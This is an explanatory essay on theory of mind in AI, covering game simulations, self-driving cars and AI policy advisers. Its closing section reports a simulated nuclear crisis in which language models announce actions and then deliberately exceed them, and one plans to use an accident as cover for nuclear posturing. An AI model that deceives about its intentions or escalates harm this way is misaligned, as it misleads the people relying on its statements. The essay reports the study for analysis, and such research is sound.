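Prediction is valuable in other games. Qi and Vul give the example of chicken, in which each player can yield or push ahead. If both yield, they get 3 each. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 6. If both push ahead, they get 0. A selfish player who assumes that the other will choose at random expects 3 from pushing ahead and 2.5 from yielding, so two such players both push ahead and get 0. A player with theory of mind can predict that such an opponent will push ahead, and yield to get 2 instead.

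Theory of mind did less well in the second set of games because Qi and Vul's agents had only a simple form of it. They assumed that other players had no theory of mind, so they predicted badly when they played each other or tit-for-tat. The advantage of prediction outweighed these mistakes only when the two players could have different payoffs.

These results don't show that theory of mind promotes cooperation, since the winners in the third set of games were selfish. The study also had no players who cared about others only if those others cared about them, so it tested theory of mind but not reciprocity. Its results are consistent with those of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues if players use theory of mind to predict what others will do or infer what they are like, and players' own values determine how they use that information.

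Knowing what others are like may be especially useful when players can't see how much helping would burden each other. Qi, Wang and Powell (2023), in *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios*, suggest that people may have evolved the ability to infer others' generosity for this reason. Suppose Alice refuses to drive Bob to the airport. Tit-for-tat treats her refusal the same whether the trip would have taken her ten minutes or made her miss a day's work, although Bob could learn much more about how much she cares about him from a refusal in the first case.

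### When it helps to be understood

Some simulations compare different depths of theory of mind. The best depth varies between them, mainly because the games differ in whether players benefit from being understood.

Devaine and colleagues studied players at five levels. A level-0 player only predicts behaviour, by estimating how often the other player makes each choice. A level-1 player assumes that the other is doing this and works out what the other expects. Players at each higher level can model all the levels below their own. The players played repeated games of up to 512 rounds.

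In hide-and-seek, a player who is easy to predict loses. Players with higher levels of theory of mind beat those with lower levels, and the simulated population ended up entirely at level 4, the highest available. But the advantage was smaller when the gap between levels was larger.

In the other game, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, like a couple choosing between boxing and the opera. Being predictable helps here, because a partner who can predict your choice can match it. The population settled at about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2, and players gained nothing from reasoning at higher levels. Two level-0 players failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 players. Two level-2 players coordinated because one decided that the other was at level 0, while the other decided that the first was at level 1, so they behaved like a level-1 player paired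 with a level-2 player.

This result underlies the claim that cooperation favours less sophisticated theory of mind, but cooperation still favours having some. Level-0 players died out in every mix of the two games, except when games lasted a single round. Devaine and colleagues also added players who simply learned to repeat whatever had worked, and these players survived only in games of up to about eight rounds. Theory of mind therefore beat behaviour prediction in these simulations.

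But coordination is an easier problem than a social dilemma, because neither player gains by refusing to match the other. Devaine and colleagues found that players at every level defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that theory of mind "alone cannot explain people's altruistic behaviour". Their players cared only about their own payoffs, so we would expect them to defect if the Bayesian Reciprocator's success depends on its values.

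Negotiators want the other side to know some things about them, such as which goods they need, but not others, such as how much they would pay. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017) simulated players who made each other offers without knowing what the other was trying to achieve. First-order theory of mind helped only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped much more, because players could consider what their own offers would reveal about their interests.

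Understanding each other can also stop players from cooperating. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a pot or leave it to grow. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles each time a player leaves it. Whoever takes it gets 80%, and the other player gets the rest. If the first player takes it immediately, they get 0.40 and the second player gets 0.10. If both leave it through all four turns, the first player gets 6.40 and the second gets 1.60. But the second player can get 3.20 instead of 1.60 by taking the pot on the last turn. The first player can foresee this and take it a turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to taking it on the first turn.

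Theory of mind can't improve on a fixed rule that happens to be right for a game. For example, a player who always takes the pot on the first turn, without thinking about anyone else, does exactly what a perfect reasoner would do. Lenaerts and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Stahl in which smarter players did no better than less smart players who happened to make the right move.

In their own simulations, each player started with a belief about when others would take the pot and then reasoned a certain number of steps from it. Suppose Alice believes that someone who didn't reason would take it on the third turn. If she reasons two steps, she expects others to anticipate this and take it on the second turn, so she takes it on the first. Players could also make mistakes at each step. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the mistake rate, 19%, and the strength of selection to best match how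 people had played in earlier experiments.

Players with theory of mind became common, and most reasoned only a few steps, most often two. They also started from overly optimistic beliefs about how long others would wait. As a result, they often took the pot about halfway through, when it was worth more to both. This depended on players making mistakes. When Lenaerts and colleagues compared one of these optimistic strategies with taking the pot immediately, the optimistic strategy lost whenever the error rate was 6% or lower.

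The result also depended on the game and on how the players reasoned. When the pot stayed the same size, players with no theory of mind dominated and took it as early as they could. With two other ways of reasoning, the simulations matched human behaviour best when most players reasoned one step or not at all. So in the centipede game, theory of mind helped players wait for a larger pot only when they reasoned imperfectly and overestimated others' patience.

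## Do self-driving cars need to read other road users' minds?

A driver who brakes to let someone else turn loses a few seconds and often saves the other person more. If drivers cared only about their own journeys, nobody would do this and traffic would be slower for everyone. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes driving as a series of social dilemmas.

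Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues name autonomous cars as one place where AI would need theory of mind, but the study they cite is about a dilemma among buyers over which ethical rule a car should follow. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people what a car should do if it could save several pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. People approved of cars that would sacrifice the passenger and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. A car could follow either rule without predicting whether the driver in front of it will give way.

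### An unprotected left turn

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Bob, an oncoming driver, slows down a little. He may have seen the car and decided to let it turn. He may not have noticed the car and be slowing for a pothole. Or he may be braking because the car has just crept forward and he thinks it is about to pull out in front of him.

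If Bob is yielding, the car should go. If he hasn't noticed the car, going could kill someone. If he braked because the car crept forward, he would probably brake again if it crept further, but he never offered to let it through. To tell these cases apart, the car would have to work out what Bob has seen, what he wants, and what he thinks the car is going to do.

Waiting for more evidence has its own risks. If the car stays still after Bob slows down, he may think it isn't going to turn, and he may speed up again just as it sets off. In heavy traffic, a car that waits until the road is completely clear may never turn. Schwarting and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis of incidents in California, in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they didn't expect. Today's cars are very different, but the example shows a cautious car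 can be hard for other people to predict.

### Planning for how people will react

The simplest way to deal with Bob is to treat him as a moving obstacle, forecasting his path and staying out of it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) objects that his path depends partly on what the car does. If the car starts to move into his lane, he will probably slow down.

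Their method begins with a model of what drivers want. In Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of this work, the human driver's reward is

R_H = w · φ(x, u_H, u_R)

Here x is the current situation, including each vehicle's position, speed and heading. The steering and acceleration of the human's car are u_H, and those of the self-driving car are u_R. The features φ are quantities such as the distance to the edge of the lane or to another car, and the weights w measure how much the driver cares about each one. The researchers learned the weights from people driving in a simulator. This is inverse planning again, with the probability of a manoeuvre proportional to exp(R_H). If R_H is 2 higher for one manoeuvre than for another, the driver is about seven times as likely to choose it.

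The car then calculates the human's best response to each manoeuvre the car could make, and picks the manoeuvre with the best outcome for itself given that response. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game because one player moves first and the other adapts.

Sadigh and colleagues' car made plans that looked social. It merged in front of a human driver because its model predicted that the human would brake, whereas a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle changes lanes behind them. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. It reversed because the model predicted that the human would then go, although nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. In a user study, people generally responded as planned.

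This method models what Bob wants and how he will respond to the car, but not what he has noticed. It assumes that he sees the car and adapts to it. If he is looking at his phone, the car will make the dangerous mistake of predicting that he will brake.

The same researchers dealt with part of this problem by giving the car an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver's internal state. The car trades this reward off against progress towards its destination. Before committing to the left turn, for example, it could edge forward to see whether Bob reacts.

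*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) uses a simulation to show why watching other drivers may not be enough. A fast driver stuck behind a self-driving car has to match its speed, so if the car only watches, it infers that the driver is happy with that speed. By provoking a reaction, the car can find out that the driver wants to go faster. It then heads for the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the driver, who soon changes lanes.

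The driver in this simulation travels faster, but on a real road, many people would be furious with a car that braked in front of them to make them change lanes. A car can use a model of people's reactions to push them around as well as to cooperate with them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) therefore penalizes the planner for the inconvenience it causes, measured against how well off the human could otherwise have been. Adding this penalty also made the planner's predictions match real human driving better, which suggests that people try to be courteous too.

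Deciding how much weight to give courtesy is hard. A car could copy the weight that human drivers seem to give it, but how people drive doesn't settle how a car ought to drive. The study also considered courtesy towards only one driver at a time, and a car that lets Bob in may delay the ten people behind it.

### Measuring selfishness as an angle

Schwarting and colleagues allowed for differences between drivers. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. They expressed it as an angle, φ, which has nothing to do with the features in Sadigh's formula. A driver's utility is

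g₁ = cos(φ₁) × r₁ + sin(φ₁) × r₂

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. Suppose yielding to the self-driving car would cost Bob 2 seconds and save the car 6. If each second counts as one unit of reward, yielding is worth this much to him:

| Bob's orientation | Angle | Value of yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 × (−2) + 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 6 = 2.8 |
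| Egoistic | 0° | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 6 = −2 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 × (−2) − 0.71 × 6 = −5.7 |

For angles between 0° and 90°, Bob yields if tan(φ) is greater than what he loses divided by what the car gains. With these numbers, he yields at any angle above about 18°. The Bayesian Reciprocator applies the same threshold to the probability it assigns to the other player being a reciprocator. No single angle, or fixed point on any other scale of generosity, describes a reciprocator.

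To estimate the angle, the car predicts how Bob would drive at each possible angle and compares the predictions with what he does. Suppose it predicts that an egoistic Bob would travel 14 metres in the next second, and that a prosocial Bob would slow down and travel 12. Bob actually travels 12.5 metres. If the predictions are typically off by about a metre, and the errors follow a bell curve, that distance is 2.7 times as likely for a prosocial Bob as for an egoistic one. If the car initially gave the two equal probability, it now puts the chance that he is prosocial at 73%.

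The car then plans its own path and predicts everyone else's at the same time. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Unlike in Sadigh's leader-follower game, no driver can move first and make the others adapt.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges by human drivers on US Highway 101. They compared the error in the predicted positions with that of a simple model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

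| Model of the drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Others are obstacles that keep their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| The same, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| The same, with an angle updated during the interaction | 0.753 |

The full model reduced the error by about 25%. Only 5 percentage points came from modeling drivers as responding to each other, and the rest came from estimating how much they cared about each other's progress. This is the clearest measurement of what a car gains by inferring a social motive from movement.

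It is less clear that the angle measures a motive. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic after two seconds and left no room. By five seconds, the same driver had dropped back to open a gap and looked more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed up and looked egoistic again. People's characters don't change that fast, so the angle may partly describe what the car is doing at the moment. That helps prediction, because a driver who has started to drop back will probably continue. Similarly, merging drivers looked more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but that may be because they were running out of lane.

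The comparison also didn't include a large neural network trained to predict traffic directly, so the result shows that the angle improves this type of model, but not that a car needs it.

A car can estimate the angle only while the other driver is in a situation that reveals it. In a simulated merge, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other, then quickly approached the true value, and drifted away again afterwards. In a simulation of the left turn, two egoistic drivers went straight past the waiting car, then an altruistic one slowed down and the car turned in the gap. Those simulated drivers had all seen the car, but Bob may not have, and an estimate of his angle is little use for predicting how he will act around a car he hasn't noticed.

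### When a car always gives way

Even if the car interprets Bob's behavior correctly, Bob still has to work out what the car will do. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied online videos of self-driving Waymo and Tesla cars, concentrating on yielding, and documented cars that struggled with it as a social interaction. A human driver who stops usually makes it clear whether they are letting someone go, for example by stopping early or waving. A self-driving car may stop for some other reason, and people nearby may not be able to tell whether it is yielding to them. These videos can show how yielding goes wrong, but not how often, since people are more likely to post a strange encounter than a smooth one.

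A self-driving car could also be too easy to predict. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball modelled crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually hold back because a driver might not stop. If they know that self-driving cars will always stop, they can walk out whenever they like. He expected this to make city streets better for pedestrians, but also to slow the cars and perhaps discourage people from using them.

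Better mind-reading would do little about this, because the pedestrian's advantage comes from understanding the car. Suppose the car estimates a 99% chance that a man stepping off the kerb is bluffing and will step back. It still has to brake, because driving on in a thousand such cases would put about ten people in its path to save a few seconds each time. Fences, fines or cameras could change what pedestrians do. Cars that sometimes failed to stop could too, but nobody should build them. People also exploit cooperative machines in laboratory games that carry no risk of injury.

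In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested something close to Millard-Ball's argument by removing the danger that makes drivers give way. They recruited 300 people online to drive small robots by remote control. Two players started at opposite ends of a single road and drove towards each other. Either could leave the road to avoid a crash, but this cut their speed by 75%. The faster they reached the other end, the more of a $1.50 bonus they kept, and they got nothing for a round in which they crashed. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

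The researchers compared four kinds of car:

- Manual cars only warned the driver of an obstacle ahead.
- Cars with automatic braking also stopped once when they got close to an obstacle, after which the driver had to decide what to do.
- Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't.
- Cars with both systems stopped once and then, if the driver kept going, slowed down and swerved.

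Both players always had the same kind of car and knew it. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | One player gave way (no messages) | Players took turns (no messages) | Players took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
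| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players time to work out who should go first, and they gave way more often. With automatic steering, nobody took turns. Players drove straight at each other, and in at least 96% of cases they hadn't swerved by the time the warning came. They acted purely in their own interest 79.3% of the time with automatic steering, compared with 13.6% without assistance.

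The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose driving straight through earns *b*, swerving by hand costs *c*, and letting the car swerve costs *c*\*.

| | Other player goes straight | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0, or *b* − *c*\* with automatic steering | *b* |
| **You swerve** | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Without assistance, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve. With automatic steering, *c*\* is no greater than *c*, so a player never loses by going straight. Shirado and colleagues call the new game a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is loose, since two players who both go straight do at least as well as two who both swerve. They might still do better by taking turns if *c*\* is more than half of *c*. Players with automatic steering lost the habit of reciprocity but earned more than anyone else, including the pairs in other conditions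 who took turns. Among pairs with messages, they earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers.

Payoffs don't fully explain how often players took turns. When the cars had both systems, automatic swerving was slow enough that pairs could earn the most by taking turns. Yet when they could send messages, pairs in these cars took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual cars. Players with this assistance also sent far fewer messages, so they may have stopped seeing the other driver as someone they could make an arrangement with.

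The researchers also switched automatic steering off halfway through for some pairs. These players did not start giving way significantly more often, which suggests the effect persists. But there were only 15 such pairs, each with only five rounds left, so a moderate recovery could have gone undetected.

None of these cars made any inferences about people, so the experiment doesn't compare cars with and without theory of mind. It does show designers that a car can change how people treat each other by changing the risks they face. A car that understood both drivers perfectly but always swerved at the last moment would have created the same incentives.

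### Waymo's record

The best evidence that cars can manage without human-like theory of mind comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The company's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes over 271 million miles, and reports that the reduction was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

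The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. That figure isn't directly comparable to Waymo's 82%, because this study counted reported crashes rather than only those with injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cautions that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Even so, modest errors in the comparison could not explain a gap this large.

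Waymo doesn't publish the software that runs in its cars, but its research papers suggest how it approaches prediction. *TNT* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) first predicts where a road user might be in a few seconds, and then a likely path to each of these possible places, called targets. The targets are goals of a sort, like the three marked points in Baker and colleagues' maze. But a target is only a place on the road, and a neural network learns from recorded traffic which targets are likely.

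*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) predicts movement without using targets. It divides movement into small steps and predicts each step from those before it, much as a language model predicts text. It predicts several road users' movements jointly, and can also predict how one would move if another made a particular manoeuvre. Like Sadigh's car, a car using this model could plan for Bob's reaction, but it wouldn't need a formula for what he wants.

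Both papers describe behaviour prediction more than theory of mind, since neither system explicitly represents what anyone believes. A network might still learn something similar internally without anyone designing it in, because whether a pedestrian has looked up helps predict whether they will stop. If the software on the road works similarly, Waymo's record counts strongly against the claim that cars need human-like theory of mind to drive safely among people.

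Crash statistics are weaker evidence of how well self-driving cars cooperate than of how safe they are, because they don't record how often a car held up a queue, missed an offer to go first, or left a cyclist unsure what it was doing. A car can keep its crash rate low partly by giving way whenever it is unsure. Waymo's half a million rides a week show that its cars don't get stuck too often to be useful, but not how much of the waiting falls to the cars and how much to other road users.

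Some cooperation on the road doesn't depend on understanding individual drivers. Sadigh describes simulations in which some self-driving cars took longer routes to relieve congested roads. Average delay in the best outcome with these altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome when everyone chose routes selfishly. To plan the routes, the system only needed to predict that human drivers would take the quickest road.

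### The November 2026 suspension

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 that were deliberately holding back the traffic behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. One officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Potter describes both events and their aftermath in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market that had them but continued rides on city streets. It said that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that the cars hit nothing.

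The construction closure had little to do with reading minds. A person who sees a row of cones understands that somebody wants to keep cars out, but a self-driving car only has to recognise the closure and stay out. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed work zones.

The traffic break is a better case for theory of mind. A car could predict exactly where the patrol vehicles were going and use that forecast to find a gap and try to pass. It should stay back because the officers want everyone to stay behind them. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break could probably work this out from seeing the officers hold traffic back.

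A model of motives would not necessarily have helped. An officer who slows down the car behind looks egoistic or even competitive when measured by social value orientation, because the formula includes only the two drivers' rewards and leaves out the people further up the road whom the officer is protecting. A car that classified the officer as a selfish driver might have been even more likely to try to get past. To understand the manoeuvre, it would have needed to consider what a police officer might be trying to achieve, and for whom.

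A rule against passing patrol vehicles during a traffic break would also have worked, and would be easier to test. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and then write others for situations like a farmer moving cattle across the road or a passer-by stepping out to warn drivers of a crash around the bend.

If the car on Interstate 280 failed to recognise the patrol vehicles as police, it needed better perception. If it recognised them and tried to pass anyway, it lacked either a rule against passing them or an understanding of what the officers were doing. Before it allows Waymo's cars back on freeways, the Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This standard concerns the cars' behaviour, so Waymo could meet it with or without theory of mind.

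## What would it add to AI that advises on public policy?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues name public policy as an area where AI would need theory of mind, but they give no example. Advising on policy covers very different tasks, such as predicting how people will respond to a new tax, helping a group keep cooperating, and advising a government in a dispute with another. Researchers have built systems for all three and tested them mostly in games and simulations.

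### Predicting how people will respond to a tax

Suppose a consultant earns $150,000, and the government takes 40% of everything above $100,000. It collects $20,000 from her in that bracket. It then raises the rate to 60% and expects to collect $30,000. But she now keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, so she turns down some projects and earns $130,000. The government collects $18,000, less than before.

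Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, compare their own tax schedules with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, in which the best tax rate at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity, G is the value the government places on leaving money with people who earn at least that much, and a describes how incomes are spread at the top. If G is 0 and a is 2, the best rate is 67% with an elasticity of 0.25 and 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. A government that measured 0.25 when taxes were low would choose 67%. But that rate gives people more reason to work less or find ways to avoid tax, so the elasticity might rise to 0.5, which would make 67% too high.

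A government can use tax records to estimate how earnings respond to tax rates without theory of mind, because it doesn't need to know why people work. Knowing why is more useful when a policy is so new that the records are a poor guide to its effects. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns observed under one policy can break down under another, because people adapt to the change. Someone who knows what people want has a better chance of predicting how they will adapt.

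*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI systems that design social and economic rules, describes a similar choice. A designer can train a model to imitate what people have done, or can try to infer what they value and assume that they will act on it. Imitation can miss sudden shifts, such as when enough people own telephones that everybody else wants one. Inferring values is difficult because different motives can explain the same behaviour. The review finds that both approaches can do badly in conditions unlike those in the data.

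The AI Economist, a 2020 system that the review describes, used no data on people's behaviour. Simulated agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, while a planner learned to set taxes that maximized productivity multiplied by equality. The agents learned to move income from one tax year to another to pay less, which a planner relying on a fixed elasticity would not have predicted. But the planner set rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues give this as an example of what can go wrong when simulated agents don't behave like people.

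Karten and colleagues tried to make the agents more realistic. They used a small language model to play 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. Each worker had a persona, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers chose how many hours to work, and another copy of the model, the planner, adjusted the tax rates once per "tax year". When a year lasted only 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, because workers were still adapting when the rates changed again. With 128 steps, it reached 90%.

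In the main comparison, the planner's taxes produced 93% more welfare than actual US federal rates. That gain depends partly on attitudes that came from the prompts, because the language model judged whether each persona would be satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost a large part of their welfare. No real workers took part, so the study doesn't show that the model understood how an actual entrepreneur or teacher would respond.

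### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Simpler games provide better evidence. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of four. In each round, players received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to share it. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group.

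The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier participants, then trained a planner to find the sharing rule that these imitations would vote for. They trained a second planner on simulated players who only maximized their own earnings. When 736 new participants tried both rules, 57% preferred the first planner's rule. The second planner's rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. But when all four players started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

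*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for a game about a shared resource. Its imitations closely predicted how much real groups would earn, how equally they would share it and how long the resource would last. The imitations also made accurate predictions for a rule that was not in their training data.

These imitations only predicted behaviour, using what players had contributed and received so far. This suggests that predicting responses to a policy doesn't always take theory of mind. But the researchers could watch hundreds of groups play the same game under different rules, whereas a finance ministry can't test a tax in hundreds of countries. Knowing people's motives might make up for the missing data, but neither study tested that.

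### Helping a group to cooperate

An adviser might also try to change how people treat each other. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that recommended who should interact with whom. The main experiment had 768 participants in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. The planner then suggested making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse.

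| Recommendations | Participants | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Groups started at about 70% cooperation on average, so only the learned planner increased it. It did this through surprisingly lenient treatment of defectors, breaking up links between them but leaving each one with a few cooperative neighbours. It also protected cooperators more as the game went on. Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout.

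A Bayesian Reciprocator would have stopped helping many of these defectors, as proportionate reciprocity requires. The planner could be more generous because it was spending other people's money. Still, the result suggests that a policy adviser shouldn't simply apply the rules that a sensible individual would use. Separating cooperators from defectors resembles how people avoid those with bad reputations, and it worked less well.

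There is some evidence that the planner learned what people were like. Its only inputs were the network and everyone's latest choices, but when McKee and colleagues examined its internal workings, they found that it tracked how cooperative each participant was. They then wrote a simple rule that imitated its recommendations using only participants' latest choices and the round number. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 more groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the planner had.

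The rule works even if the planner doesn't know whether a defector is selfish or is reacting to neighbours who defected first. A few cooperative neighbours may win back a defector who is reacting, and a selfish one can exploit only those few. A policymaker who can find a measure like this needs much less theory of mind than Bob did after his accidental refusal.

The shared-resource study tells a similar story. Groups of four drew on a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager gave each player some units, and players decided how many to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200. The researchers compared ways of sharing out the pool in 160 groups:

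- If the manager gave everyone the same amount, players kept too much and the pool usually ran out. Only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds.
- If it gave in proportion to what players had just returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return after that.
- Under a learned planner, 65% of games lasted, most of them with all four still taking part. Players earned about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule.

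The planner typically cut defectors off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. The researchers reduced this to a formula in which the weight on equal sharing is (pool / 200)²², with the rest of the pool shared in proportion to what players had returned. At 190 units the weight is 32%, and at 180 it is 10%. This formula did about as well as the original planner. A retrained planner later earned players more than the formula did, but divided the earnings less equally, and players said they would rather play under the formula again. They also found the formula fairer and easier to understand, although the researchers had explained it to them in more detail. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns a learned planner into simple rules, for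 larger simulated networks.

In the redistribution game, the planner had no memory and could not follow individual players from one round to the next. Its rule rewarded players for the proportion of their own money they contributed and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. The rule won 66% of votes against equal sharing, 61% against returning each player's own contribution with interest, and 54.5% against a rule that rewarded the proportion contributed without penalizing low contributors. The researchers also trained 61 people to share out the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won. These people could remember what each player had done and presumably had a normal theory of mind, but players preferred the planner's rule to theirs 62% of the time. This shows that the planner could do better without a theory of mind, but not that having one was useless to the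 people, who had far less practice at the game.

These planners mostly learned which interventions worked. But researchers trained each one for a single game, and the case for theory of mind is strongest when the game changes.

### Reading an opponent in a crisis

A government in a crisis faces a particular opponent and may have to act before it has seen much of that opponent's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender (−95) to full nuclear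 war (1,000), but the models saw only descriptions, not the numbers.

The models often described their opponents accurately. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened, and GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would go further than it had announced when that suited it. But GPT-5.2 also attributed this to Claude's poor judgement of itself, although Claude's private reasoning showed that it was exceeding its announcements on purpose. Payne calls these assessments spontaneous, but the instructions required the models to judge their opponents' credibility and self-knowledge every turn.

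| Model | Average forecast error, in points | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 79% | 29% |

Claude was the best forecaster and crossed both thresholds most often. This shows that a model can read opponents fairly well without responding proportionately, though three models are too few to show that reading opponents well leads to escalation. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

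Claude identified the danger of escalation in two of the games but responded differently each time. Against Gemini, it recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it backed down. Against a copy of itself, it wrote that they were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes to avoid looking weak.

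*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) draws the same distinction in theory. It measures the value of theory of mind by how accurate an agent's beliefs are, because even an agent with accurate beliefs may act against them.

The design of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, one side's gain was the other's loss, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would be a disaster. In such a contest, a player who understands an opponent will use that understanding to win, as the selfish players in Qi and Vul's simulations did. Real crises are different because both sides lose in a nuclear war. But the scoring may not be the only reason the models escalated. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more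 aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

The simulation also included accidents, in which the computer sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. This is the same problem as Bob's accidental refusal, with much higher stakes. Some models planned to exploit the confusion, when they could have admitted the accident or considered that their opponent might have had one. Claude reasoned that its own accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

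Better theory of mind would have helped in some games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them against other models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had extrapolated from its opponent's past behavior when it should have predicted what a leader about to lose everything would want to do next.

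### Misjudgement and surveillance

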